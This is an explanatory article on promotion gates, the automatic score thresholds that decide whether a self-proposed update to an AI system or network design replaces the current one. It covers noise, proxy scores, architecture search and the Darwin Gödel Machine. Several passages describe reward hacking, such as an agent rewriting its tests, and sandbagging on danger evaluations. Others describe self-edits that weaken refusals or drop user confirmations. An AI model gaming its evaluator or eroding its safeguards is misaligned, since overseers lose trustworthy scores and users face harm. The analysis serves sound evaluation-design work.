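# Promotion gates for AI-designed models and algorithms: how fixed evaluation thresholds work and fail

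## What a promotion gate is and where AI research uses one

A promotion gate is a rule that decides, from evaluation results, whether a newly proposed version of an AI system replaces the version in use. These gates matter because software can now propose changes to AI systems faster than people can check them. In early 2026 the researcher Andrej Karpathy used an AI coding agent to improve the training code of a small language model. Kahn (2026) reported in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that shortened training. The agent worked on one file to improve one metric, and each run had a fixed time limit.

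*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes many current systems as following a similar pattern. An agent proposes an update to itself, such as a code patch, a rewritten prompt or a new checkpoint (a saved set of trained model weights). An automated gate must then accept or reject the update within a finite time.

### One round of the loop

Suppose a company runs a coding agent that repairs faulty programs. The agent consists of a fixed language model and a harness, meaning the prompts, tools and rules around that model. The company has 200 repair tasks with automatic tests, and the version now in use, called the incumbent, solves 120 of them.

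A second language model, the proposer, reads the logs of the 80 failures and suggests a new instruction to run the repaired program before submitting it, without asking the user first. In other systems the proposer is a search algorithm or the agent itself. The agent with the new instruction is a candidate. The evaluator, here a script that runs the tests and counts the solved tasks, scores the candidate on the same 200 tasks, and the candidate solves 128. Under the company's rule, a candidate must solve at least six more tasks than the incumbent, so the gate promotes it. It is now the successor. The proposer bases its next suggestion on this version, and the gate compares the next candidate with its score of 128. If the candidate had solved only 124 tasks, the gate would have discarded it and kept the incumbent.

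The company wants an agent that repairs its customers' programs without causing damage. Nobody can measure that directly, so the company uses the number of these 200 tasks solved as a proxy score, a measurable stand-in. Reward hacking is when a candidate raises the proxy score without doing what the score was meant to measure, for instance by rewriting the tests so that they pass.

The 200 tasks are also only a sample. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines the true performance V of a system as its expected score over the whole distribution of tasks, and the true improvement of candidate B over incumbent A as V(B) − V(A). A gate can measure only the average difference on its sample. To check a promotion, the company can test both versions on held-out tasks, which played no part in producing or selecting the candidate. If the successor solves 300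 of 500 held-out tasks and the old version solves 299, most of the eight-task gain was probably luck.

Real gates differ mainly in what a candidate must achieve at the comparison step. The simplest is the greedy gate, which accepts any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, call it a common approach. *HarnessEvolve* (2026) is stricter. It requires a candidate to gain at least a set margin on the current batch of tasks and lose no more than a set tolerance on any recent batch, and a separate agent checks the edited files for leaked answers. For a customer-service agent in production, *CARE* (2026) averages two percentages, the accuracy in simulated conversations and the share of inspected conversations without a serious fault. A candidate needs only to match the deployed version on this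 average, but it must then go through an online comparison and get human approval before release. The designers knowingly accept that, with averaging, a large gain on one measure can offset a small loss on the other.

### Three families of systems

Neural architecture search automates the design of neural networks. Its candidates are network designs, and its standard goal, as White, Safari and colleagues (2022) give it in *Neural Architecture Search*, is to find the design a in a search space A that minimises

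L_val(w\*(a), a), where w\*(a) = argmin_w L_train(w, a).

Neural architecture search aims to find the design with the lowest loss on separate validation data, after each design's weights w have been trained to fit the training data as well as they can. The field dates to the late 1980s and became popular after a 2017 paper by Zoph and Le. Common search spaces hold from a few thousand designs to more than 10²⁰, so most methods estimate a design's score without training it fully.

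Evolutionary code search keeps a population of programs, varies them, scores the results and retains the better ones, as lecture notes from the University of Virginia describe. In FunSearch, a 2023 system from Google DeepMind, a language model wrote variants of a single Python function, and its successor AlphaEvolve extended this to whole codebases. NVIDIA's AVO uses a full coding agent for the variation step, so it can test and debug changes before committing them. In seven days of work on attention kernels, the low-level graphics-processor routines at the core of language models, AVO explored more than 500 directions and committed 40 versions. The candidates can also be agents or parts of agents. EvoSkill evolves written instructions for an agent and keeps a new one only if it raises the score on a validation set. The lecture notes call this set held out, but strictly it is not, because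 it is used to select the instructions.

Automated researchers take on more of the scientific process. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, which generates ideas, runs experiments, writes papers and reviews them. Its experiments pass through four stages, and the best-performing checkpoint from each stage is the starting point for the next. Karpathy applied the 20 changes from his own automated researcher to a larger model and got an 11% speed-up. He expects frontier laboratories to work the same way, with swarms of agents that tune small models and "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales".

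These systems differ in whether a promotion also changes the agent that proposes changes. Karpathy's agent tuned a different, much smaller model without changing itself. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent edits its own code, and the edited agent writes later edits. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "recursive" for this stronger case, in which a gain increases the capacity to produce further gains. A bad promotion in such a system can weaken both the product and the process that would have to repair it.

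### From proofs to benchmark scores

The first self-modifying programs relied on people to sort good changes from bad. EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, could rewrite its own problem-solving rules. But its success depended heavily on a user who interpreted the output and pruned unproductive rules (Ren, Chen et al., 2026, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*). In the mid-1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber and his collaborators automated this step with the success-story algorithm, which undid self-modifications that had not led to a lasting increase in the rate of reward.

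*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) later proposed a much stricter gate. The machine it describes starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a proof searcher, and a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, the known properties of its environment, and a utility function to maximise. The searcher looks for a program that would rewrite the machine, along with a proof that running this program now yields higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. The rewrite runs only after the searcher finds both, and it may replace any part of the machine, including the proof searcher.

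The value of leaving the code alone includes every better rewrite that the unmodified machine might still find, so the proof has to show that rewriting now is better than waiting. A modern gate compares only two current scores. Because the Gödel machine requires a proof, it must ignore every improvement that it cannot prove. Some improvements will be unprovable in principle, because Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. Many more will be out of reach because the machine has limited time and memory.

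This second limit is decisive for real AI systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that, without restrictive assumptions, nobody can prove in practice that a change to an AI system will help. For example, a testing tool that improves one coding agent may confuse another. They therefore ran each modified agent on coding benchmarks instead of requiring a proof. They explicitly assume that a higher benchmark score indicates better coding ability, and hence a better ability to self-modify. Descendants of the Gödel machine therefore depend on the benchmark being a good one, which is harder to check than whether the original machine's axioms were true.

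Gates based on scores had already worked in games. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, trained on games that its best version so far played against itself, and a new version replaced that one only after beating it in 55% of their games. The follow-up program, AlphaZero, had no gate. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) explains that AlphaZero updated one network continuously and always used the latest weights. AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. This is weak evidence against gates, because AlphaZero changed several other things too. It also learned in many small numerical steps, and further training can correct a bad step, whereas a rewritten prompt or program can't be corrected gradually in this way.

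### Performance gates and danger thresholds

All of these are performance gates, which promote a candidate that scores high enough. Developers of the most capable models also use danger thresholds. Their safety policies name hazardous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, and call for stronger safeguards or a halt once a model reaches a certain level.

Performance gates and danger thresholds put opposite pressures on the score. A performance gate keeps whatever scores high, so over many rounds it collects candidates that were lucky or exploited the evaluator along with those that are better. A team that wants to show progress has little reason to tell them apart. At a danger threshold, a high score brings the developer delays and expense, so a low one is welcome. A poor harness or too few attempts can produce a low score without any dishonesty. A model that recognises the test might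 also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

Performance gates and danger thresholds also differ in which error is safer. If a test understates what a model can do, a performance gate misses an improvement, but a danger threshold lets a hazardous model through without safeguards. A performance gate should therefore require the candidate to beat the incumbent even on a low estimate of its ability, and a danger threshold should require the model to stay below the line even on a high estimate. The same test can serve both purposes, but it then needs two cut-offs with different margins. For example, a benchmark for finding software flaws measures progress for a coding product and hazard for a cybersecurity policy.

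### False promotion and false rejection

A performance gate can make two errors. A false promotion accepts a candidate that is not truly better than the incumbent, and a false rejection turns down one that is. Moser and colleagues call a gate sound if it never makes the first error and complete if it never makes the second. A gate that rejects everything is sound, and one that accepts everything is complete. They prove that no gate can be both for unrestricted programs.

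How the errors trade off depends on how good the proposals are. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, give the condition under which a gate improves a system on average:

π α G > (1 − π) β L.

Here π is the share of proposals that are beneficial, G is their mean gain, and L is the mean loss from the others. The gate accepts a fraction α of the beneficial proposals and a fraction β of the harmful ones. Suppose 3 proposals in 100 are beneficial, which is about the rate at which Karpathy's agent found improvements, and gains and losses are equal in size. A gate that accepts every good proposal and only 5% of the bad ones makes the system worse, because 0.03 is less than 0.97 × 0.05, or 0.0485. To break even, it would have to cut β to about 3%. This calculation somewhat overstates the harm in most real searches, where many failed ideas are neutral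 and L is smaller, but a proposer that is usually wrong still needs a strict gate.

Adding a second test can make a gate stricter if it catches harmful candidates that the first test misses. If each test passes 5% of harmful candidates and their errors are independent, only 0.25% of harmful candidates will pass both, but the figure stays at 5% if both tests pass the same ones.

A single accuracy figure doesn't show which error a gate tends to make. Yamada and colleagues compared the AI Scientist's automated reviewer with a conference's real decisions on papers from 2025. The reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected and rejected 17% of those it had accepted. Human reviewers in a 2021 consistency experiment at another conference had the reverse rates, 17% and 52%. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accepted and rejected papers, is 0.66 for both, but the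 automated reviewer would let through far more weak work if used as a gate.

False promotions also last longer than false rejections. A rejected idea can come back in a later round, but a harmful update that passes becomes the base for later updates, so the loss may persist, as Gao and colleagues point out. In the repair example, a lucky 128 does further damage if the company keeps it as the score to beat, because the next candidate may be better than the incumbent and still fail to beat it.

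### Three ways a gate fails

The gain may be noise. Suppose the repair company's candidate and incumbent are equally good but get different results on 40 of the 200 tasks. Chance alone then gives the candidate a lead of six or more about one time in five. In experiments on three benchmarks with two language models, Gao and colleagues found that on average 45.59% of the updates a greedy gate accepted were inferior. Large test sets reduce this error but don't eliminate it. Sun and colleagues used sets of 2,000 and 10,000 examples, and up to 20.7% of promotions were false under the methods they compared with their own. The error arises partly because a search tests many candidates on the same tasks and uses earlier results to produce later candidates.

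A proposer may game the score. Moser and colleagues write that once it can anticipate the gate, it can "optimize the gate" instead of the intended goal. A search that keeps whatever scores well can do this without any intent. A repair agent that rewrites its tests will pass them on every run, so repeating the evaluation or adding tasks of the same kind only makes the false result look more certain. Putting the tests out of the agent's reach helps, as does inspecting how it got its score.

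The third failure can occur when the gain is real and nobody has tampered with anything, because the score omits something that matters. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns of candidates that remain useful on tasks while they widen an agent's authority over its tools, suppress a required confirmation or weaken its refusals. Such changes are easy to make where safeguards are part of the harness. In the experiments of *Masked Erosion* (2026), the safeguards are text that the proposer is allowed to edit like any other. The repair company's new instruction has this flaw because it tells the agent to run programs without asking the user. That is harmless on 200 test tasks in an isolated environment, but it could delete a customer's data outside it. A held-out set of further repair tasks, however large, would not reveal the problem, because the agent may well have become better at repairing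 programs.

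## Choosing a score cheap enough for every candidate

In the repair example, scoring a candidate takes one run through 200 tasks. Scoring a new network design takes far more computation, because it requires training the network first. *Delta-Based Neural Architecture Search* (Adhikari, Timofte and Ignatov, 2026) reports that early architecture searches took up to 22,400 GPU-days. A gate for such candidates needs a score that takes less computation, and researchers in neural architecture search have long experimented with such scores.

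White and colleagues distinguish the search space of permitted designs from the search strategy, which picks the next design to try, and the performance estimate, which predicts how good that design would be after full training. In a promotion gate, the proposer is responsible for the space and the strategy, and the evaluator is responsible for the estimate.

Accuracy after full training is a proxy for usefulness, and a quick estimate of that accuracy is a proxy for the proxy. Below, "quick score" means the estimate and "full score" means the accuracy after full training.

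### Four shortcuts

The simplest shortcut is to stop training early, after a few epochs (passes through the training data). Another is to use a smaller dataset or network. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) describes searches for image models in which the network used during the search stacks 8 copies of a small building block and the final network stacks 20.

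Weight sharing saves more compute. The search trains one large network that contains every candidate as a sub-network, and each candidate uses the weights of its sub-network. Scoring thousands of designs then takes about as much compute as training one. Training-free scores take even less, because they are calculated from a property of the untrained network, such as the size of its gradients on a single batch of data.

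Each shortcut biases the score towards certain designs. Short training runs favour designs that learn quickly, small networks favour designs that work well in small networks, and borrowed weights favour designs that perform well with weights trained for many designs at once.

### Measuring whether two scores agree

A gate compares candidates, so a cheap score can be far too low and still be useful, as long as it puts candidates in the right order. Rank correlation measures this. It is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Spearman's version, for n candidates without ties, is

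ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a candidate's two ranks. Kendall's version, τ, is the number of pairs that both scores put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the number of pairs.

Suppose five network designs get these accuracies:

| Candidate | Cheap score (1 epoch) | Rank | Full score | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
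| A | 62% | 1 | 90% | 3 | 4 |
| B | 61% | 2 | 93% | 1 | 1 |
| C | 60% | 3 | 92% | 2 | 1 |
| D | 50% | 4 | 85% | 4 | 0 |
| E | 40% | 5 | 80% | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. Of the ten pairs, eight agree and two (A with B, and A with C) disagree, so τ = 0.6. Despite these fairly high correlations, a gate that promotes the candidate with the best proxy score picks A, which is third best and three points less accurate than the best candidate. The agreement comes from D and E, which nobody would have promoted anyway; among A, B and C alone, ρ is −0.5.

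A score that takes little compute easily separates bad designs from good ones, but a gate in a mature search has to distinguish between good ones.

### What the older searches found

Li and Talwalkar trained four small language models, each the winner of a separate search, for 3,600 epochs. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. After 300 epochs the four scores were within 0.2 of each other, and the network from DARTS, a popular search method, was last. By 500 epochs it had moved up to second, where it stayed. One of the two networks tied for second at 300 epochs finished last. The eventual winner led at every checkpoint, so a gate that promoted only the leader would have picked it. The experiment shows that rankings can change with training length, but four networks are too few to estimate how often this happens.

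The full score can be unstable too. *Heed the Noise in Performance Evaluations in Neural Architecture Search* (Dushatskiy, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2022) trained networks that outline the prostate in medical scans, using two random seeds for each design. The seed sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Among the top 20% of designs from one search, Spearman's correlation between the two seeds was below 0.1, and the best design differed between seeds. This is probably a severe case, because such datasets often hold only tens of scans. However, the same comparison on a standard image benchmark gave a similar result.

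Noise of this size limits how accurate any score that takes little compute can appear. If two full runs correlate at 0.1, even a perfect estimate of each design's average quality would correlate with a single run at only about 0.3. The top-scoring design also owes its rank partly to luck. Dushatskiy and colleagues tried averaging 5 or 15 training runs per design, with different seeds and data splits, while holding the total number of runs constant. The searches could test fewer designs this way, but every search algorithm they tried found better ones.

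Weight sharing had a worse record. DARTS trains a blend of all possible operations at each point in the network and gradually adjusts their proportions. At the end it keeps only the operation with the largest share at each point, so the final network differs from the one the search scored. *SGAS* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2019) ran DARTS ten times and compared the ranking during the search with the ranking after full training. Kendall's τ was 0.16 for one variant and −0.29 for the other, but with only ten networks, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The paper's own method fixes one operation at a time during the search, so the scored network gradually becomes the final one. Its τ was 0.56 under one selection rule and 0.42 under another.

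In 2020 Arber Zela and co-authors described a collapse of differentiable search, the family of methods that includes DARTS. As the search went on, its objective kept improving while the networks it chose got worse. A gate based only on that objective would have shown steady progress.

### Where a cheap ranking held up

Nekrasov, Shen and Reid (2019) found stronger agreement in *Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures*, where they searched for small networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They trained 40 designs on the search schedule and again on a longer one. Spearman's correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.90 for 20 randomly drawn designs and 0.73 for 20 from their trained proposer.

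The longer schedule was only about 25 epochs, against 10 for the shorter one, while the final reported networks trained for 1,000. The experiment therefore shows only that results from the shorter schedule predict results from the longer one. The lower figure for the trained proposer fits the five-candidate example, since a good proposer produces designs of similar quality, which are harder to rank. If that is the reason, a score that takes little compute becomes less reliable as the search succeeds.

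### Random search as a yardstick

A search can produce a good network even if its quick score is nearly useless, because most designs in the space may be good. Comparing the search with random selection tests for this. Li and Talwalkar found that earlier papers had compared against too few random designs, sometimes only one or eight. They gave random search about as much computing time as DARTS used and stopped weak designs early, which let them try more than 300. The best reached a perplexity of 56.4, compared with published figures of 56.3 for ENAS, a leading method, and 55.7 for DARTS.

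Random search with shared weights did better than both, at 55.5, but a second run with new seeds did worse, at 56.5. That one-point difference between two runs of the same method is larger than the gap between most of the methods.

Random search does well only where people have already filled the space with good designs. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) reports that in a compact space, the best of 160 random designs had an error rate of 11.28% on an image task called CIFARTile. In einspace, a much more open space, the best of 1,000 random designs had an error rate of 69.10%. The corresponding figures on a language task were 0.46% and 12.99%, though on a third task the gap was only five points. Nekrasov and colleagues also found that their trained proposer reliably beat random sampling. Beating random search therefore proves little in an open space, though it is a demanding baseline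 in a narrow one.

### Searches led by language models

Most of these results concern small networks and fixed sets of operations. Newer systems ask a language model to write the design as a program. The space of possible designs is then open-ended, and no single large network can contain every candidate, so weight sharing no longer applies. The systems described below train each candidate from scratch, for a short time or at a small size.

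Adhikari and colleagues had three language models edit existing image classifiers. A candidate passed their gate if its code was new enough and it reached 40% accuracy after one epoch. They applied the same cut-off to six datasets, including a face dataset with two classes, where random guessing would pass with about 50% accuracy.

To test the one-epoch score, they trained the leading designs from each language model for 50 epochs. They report a Spearman correlation of 0.926 for one model, Mistral, as evidence that the score reliably preserves rankings. *Convergence Theory for Iterative LLM-Based Neural Architecture Search* (Adhikari, Timofte and Ignatov, 2026), their companion paper, gives correlations of 0.635 and 0.495 for the other models, and the 0.495 is not statistically significant. Each correlation was computed from only 12 to 16 designs. The Mistral group also mixes digit, face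 and house-number classifiers. Some of those tasks are easier than others, and even a crude score would reflect that difference. A gate never compares a digit classifier with a face classifier, so the 0.926 probably overstates how well the score would work in use. The group with the 0.495 correlation contained only digit classifiers.

The companion paper also offers a formula for predicting when a cheap score will work. Let S be the variance of the full scores across designs, divided by the variance of the gap between full and cheap scores. If the gap is random noise and everything follows a normal distribution, then

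ρ = (6/π) arcsin(r/2), where r = 1/√(1 + 1/S).

The message is sensible, since designs must differ by more than the noise before a low-compute score can rank them. But the formula fits these data poorly, giving about 0.48, 0.10 and 0.10 against observed values of 0.93, 0.64 and 0.50. One likely reason is that some designs gain more than others from further training even when the ranking stays the same, and the formula counts those unequal gains as noise. The formula can serve as a warning sign, but it can't replace measuring the correlation.

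### ASI-Arch

The best-known system of this kind is ASI-Arch, which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) present in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*. It searched for linear attention designs, whose cost grows in proportion to the length of the text, unlike standard attention, whose cost grows with the square of the length. The baseline was an existing design called DeltaNet. Each candidate's score was

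fitness = ⅓ [σ(loss improvement) + σ(benchmark improvement) + judge],

where σ is a squashing function that limits the effect of very large gains. The judge is a language model that rates novelty, efficiency and elegance, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

The search ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of the candidates beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues retrained about 150 at 340 million parameters, kept 105, and trained five of those at 1.3 billion. Averaged over 14 accuracy benchmarks, the best of the five beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points, while Mamba2, a strong human design, beat it by 0.34. Across all five, the average gain over DeltaNet was 0.77 points on benchmarks used during the search but only 0.29 on six new ones.

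In the published scores for the 105 survivors, a design's benchmark average at 20 million parameters was a poor predictor of its average at 340 million. The two dozen designs with the highest averages at 20 million averaged 43.3 at 340 million, and the others averaged 43.5. The top design at 340 million had been in the lower half at 20 million. One cause is that the test was small. With 500 questions from each of seven benchmarks, an average has a standard error of about 0.8 points, and the survivors' mean lead over the stronger baseline, Gated DeltaNet, was only 1.1 points.

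Training loss was a better predictor of results at the larger size. The ten designs with the lowest loss at 20 million parameters averaged 3.425 at 340 million, and the ten with the highest averaged 3.448. The list leaves out rejected designs, so it understates how well both scores work across the full range and can't show how many good designs the first stage rejected.

The baselines also changed places. On the same seven benchmarks, Gated DeltaNet led DeltaNet by 0.9 points at 340 million parameters but trailed it by 0.9 at 1.3 billion. Since the gap between two known designs shifted that much, a 0.97-point lead for the best of five looks less secure.

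After about 900 experiments, the squashing function had flattened the two measured terms, so the judge's opinion had more influence on the score. Xu and colleagues intended this, to keep any single metric from dominating. But efficiency affected the score only through the judge's opinion, though a separate rule stopped runs more than twice as slow as the baseline. The five finalists train 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and use at least 40% more memory.

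The developers ran all of these tests themselves, and no independent group appears to have published one at larger scale. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports the same gain, nearly three times Mamba2's, but it repeats the earlier results without retesting them.

### Current practice

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) fixes one of these problems by giving every design the same amount of computation, so a design that needs more computation per word trains on less text. Sixteen AI agents proposed changes to a design called GDN2, and the search evaluated 63 candidates at 150 million parameters. The score combined text prediction, common-sense reasoning and retrieval of facts from a long passage. The winner, CFDN, also beat GDN2 in every category at 1.3 billion parameters.

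Its lead in retrieval shrank along the way. On the quick retrieval test used in the search, CFDN scored 50.0% against 28.9% for GDN2. On the full test at the same size it scored 29.8% against 25.8%, and at 1.3 billion parameters 67.3% against 66.9%. The full results for all four designs show that some measures carry over to larger models much better than others:

| Design | Common sense, 150M | Common sense, 1.3B | Retrieval, 150M | Retrieval, 1.3B |
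|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 42.9 | 53.7 | 16.9 | 55.0 |
| KDA | 41.9 | 53.9 | 22.0 | 59.1 |
| GDN2 | 43.6 | 52.7 | 25.8 | 66.9 |
| CFDN | 43.3 | 54.5 | 29.8 | 67.3 |

The retrieval ranking is identical at both sizes. In common-sense reasoning, the three existing designs finish in exactly the reverse order.

Liu and colleagues also ran a search that scored only text prediction, much as Karpathy's agent did. Its winner did better on one of two text-prediction tests but worse on the other, and worse on reasoning and retrieval. They suggest that an average over many words hides how well a model predicts the few that determine whether an answer is right. They ran each search only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

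Large developers now rarely rely on a single small run. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ArchSpace*, describe comparison across several compute budgets as standard in industry, and offer a public version. A contributor trains the new design and the baseline at five budgets, the largest 100 times the smallest, and fits a curve to each:

L(C) = L∞ + αC^(−γ).

Here C is the computation used, L∞ is the loss that no amount of computation would remove, and α and γ describe how fast the rest falls. If a design's advantage shrinks as C grows, its curve converges with the baseline's. Designs that pass go on to a longer test with 1 billion parameters.

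For two baseline designs, fuller versions of these curves predicted the loss to within 0.5% at up to ten times the largest budget. That isn't accurate enough to choose between designs that differ by 0.3%. Predictions were up to 1.7% too high in the longer test, where the models were trained on far more text for their size.

Wang and colleagues compare models only after each has finished its training schedule, because an earlier comparison can pick the wrong one. Training usually ends with a phase in which the learning rate, the size of each update, falls towards zero. Runs with a low learning rate were ahead before that phase, but a run with a higher rate was best after it.

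### What to check before trusting a cheap score

The basic check is to measure the rank correlation between the low-compute score and the full-training score on the gate's own candidates. This requires fully training a sample from across the range of low-compute scores, including some candidates that the gate would reject. Twenty candidates are barely enough, because a measured correlation of 0.5 could then reflect a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. With 100 candidates, the range narrows to roughly 0.3 to 0.65. Training some candidates twice shows how much of the disagreement between the two scores is noise in the full-training score.

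The relevant correlation between low-compute and full scores is the one among candidates good enough to promote, on a single task. A designer should also calculate how much full score is lost by picking the candidate that ranks first on the low-compute score, which was three points in the five-candidate example. This loss is easier to act on than a correlation because the designer can weigh it against the extra compute that longer training needs.

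Each part of a combined score needs its own check, since retrieval scores may carry over to larger models when common-sense reasoning scores do not. Speed and memory use are easy to measure, so a judge doesn't need to estimate them. Other properties, such as how easy a network is to attack, need separate tests because accuracy does not measure them.

Running random selection from the same space with the same budget also helps. If random selection does as well as the search, the low-compute score is adding nothing. All these measurements go out of date, because the proposer keeps moving towards designs that score well and the remaining candidates become harder to tell apart. A designer should therefore keep fully training a few candidates throughout the search, including some chosen at random from those the gate rejected.

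## Setting the stages and cut-offs

A search can run a quick test on every candidate and save longer tests for those that look promising. Each stage needs a cut-off. The designer must also choose which candidates to build on and which one will finally replace the version in use. A greedy gate uses one comparison for all these decisions, so the highest scorer becomes both the product and the starting point for the next round. Most of the systems below separate these decisions.

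### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts from a simple coding agent, a fixed language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) with two tools. One tool runs shell commands, and the other views files and overwrites them whole. The main benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from software projects. Each of the 80 rounds has these steps:

1. The system draws a parent from the archive, which at first holds only the starting agent.
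2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, and describes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can no longer edit code, the system discards it.
5. A child that still works attempts 50 more tasks.
6. If it solves more than 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two, it attempts another 140, for a total of 200.
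7. Every child that can still edit code joins the archive, whatever its score.

Using stages avoids most of the testing. Running 80 agents on 200 tasks each would take 16,000 attempts. Only about half of the agents could still edit code, so the first two stages took roughly 2,850 attempts, and the third took 140 more for each agent that reached it. One run still took about two weeks.

Zhang and colleagues chose the 40% cut-off as a rule of thumb, based on the noise in trial runs. The noise on 60 tasks is large enough that an agent that would solve 45% of such tasks in the long run has about a one-in-four chance of missing the cut-off. Missing it does little harm here, because the cut-off affects only how precisely the system measures an agent. The agent stays in the archive with its 60-task score and can still produce child agents.

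The choice of parent depends on a weight,

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks the agent solved and n is the number of its children that can edit code. The chance of selection is proportional to w. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has nine working children gets a weight of 0.050. An agent that solves only 20% and has no children gets 0.047, so the system is almost as likely to pick it.

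The best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. Its line of ancestors had added tools for viewing part of a file and replacing a single passage. It could also make several attempts at a task and have another model pick the best. A second search used Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, and tested its agents with a different model, o3-mini. Zhang and colleagues then tried the best agent from each search under new conditions:

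| Search that produced the agent | New condition | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot tasks | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench tasks | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The SWE-bench agent kept its advantage with other models and on a benchmark its search had never used. Zhang and colleagues also read the Polyglot results as evidence of general improvement, but this evidence is much weaker. A gain of 4.5 points is within the noise for 200 tasks, and the gains with the two Claude models are only about one point. The Polyglot search may mostly have fixed problems specific to o3-mini.

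### AlphaEvolve and the route into production

AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) improves a program that the user supplies. The user marks the parts of the code that may change and writes an evaluation function that returns one or more scores. In each round, the system draws a parent program and several others from a database and shows them, with their scores, to Google's Gemini models. The models propose an edit, and the system runs the new program and stores promising results.

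The database combines two older ideas. MAP-Elites keeps the best program in each of several categories. Island models let separate populations evolve side by side, which stops one early success from taking over. When Novikov and colleagues gave the models the same initial program every time instead of using the database, results were worse on both problems they tried.

Users can set up an evaluation cascade, a series of increasingly difficult tests in which a program reaches the next test only if it did well enough on all the earlier ones. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of proposals where its predecessor FunSearch needed millions, so it can use about 100 hours of computing on a single candidate. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* recommends that customers keep each evaluation to about 10 minutes or less, so the loop doesn't slow down, and use a cascade if the full test takes longer.

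The evaluation function can return several scores. Novikov and colleagues found that adding metrics often improved results even on the one metric they cared about. They suggest that programs that do well on different metrics give the language model more varied examples. Google Cloud advises using three to five metrics, because with more than that, almost no program is worse than another on every metric, and the scores no longer guide the search.

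Google tried AlphaEvolve on four parts of its own computing systems:

| Program | How Google ensured correctness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for assigning jobs to data-centre machines | The rule only ranks machines that can already run the job | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity |
| Rule for dividing up matrix multiplications in Gemini's training | The rule changes how the work is split, not the mathematics | Kernel 23% faster, Gemini training time down 1% |
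| Arithmetic circuit in an AI chip | Verification methods and review by the chip's designers | Fewer unnecessary bits |
| Compiled code for attention | Comparison with the original on random inputs, then expert confirmation for all inputs | Kernel 32% faster |

The first two programs went into production after tests on data that the search had not used. For the scheduling rule, engineers ran a simulator on recent workloads, released the rule to the whole fleet and then took measurements that confirmed the gain. For the Gemini rule, they collected the matrix sizes that real users needed, used half in the search and kept the rest for the final test. The circuit went into the design of an upcoming chip, although later design tools found the same saving independently. Novikov and colleagues do not report putting the attention code into production.

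In the first two cases, the search could change only a part of the system that affects speed but cannot produce a wrong answer. Restricting candidates this way makes gating much easier, because the gate has to measure only performance.

### Rejecting incorrect candidates or penalising them

Google's guidance recommends two different ways to score a candidate that produces wrong answers. *Quantify the optimization target* treats correctness as a hard gate, so an incorrect program gets a failure score however fast it is. It calls this the main defence against gaming the metric. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends a failure score such as −10,000 for code that will not run or breaks a security policy, but partial credit for code that runs and gives some wrong answers, so a program that passes four of five tests should score 0.8. It recommends graded penalties even for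 constraints that the final program must meet.

Partial credit guides the search when nearly all early candidates fail, because it scores near misses above hopeless attempts instead of giving every failure the same score. The risk is that a candidate can make up for its errors with a high score elsewhere.

Suppose a program's score is its speed relative to the incumbent, minus a weight w times the share of tests it fails. The incumbent scores 1. A candidate that skips a necessary step runs twice as fast and fails one test in five, so it scores 1.8 and wins if w = 1, but scores 0 and loses if w = 10. Even with w = 10, a program that returns without computing anything might run 100 times as fast, fail every test and score 90.

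Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* describes this problem and recommends using a much larger weight, telling the model explicitly that such solutions are invalid, and checking the winners on held-out data. But the designer can't be sure that any weight is large enough without knowing how large the gain from cheating could be.

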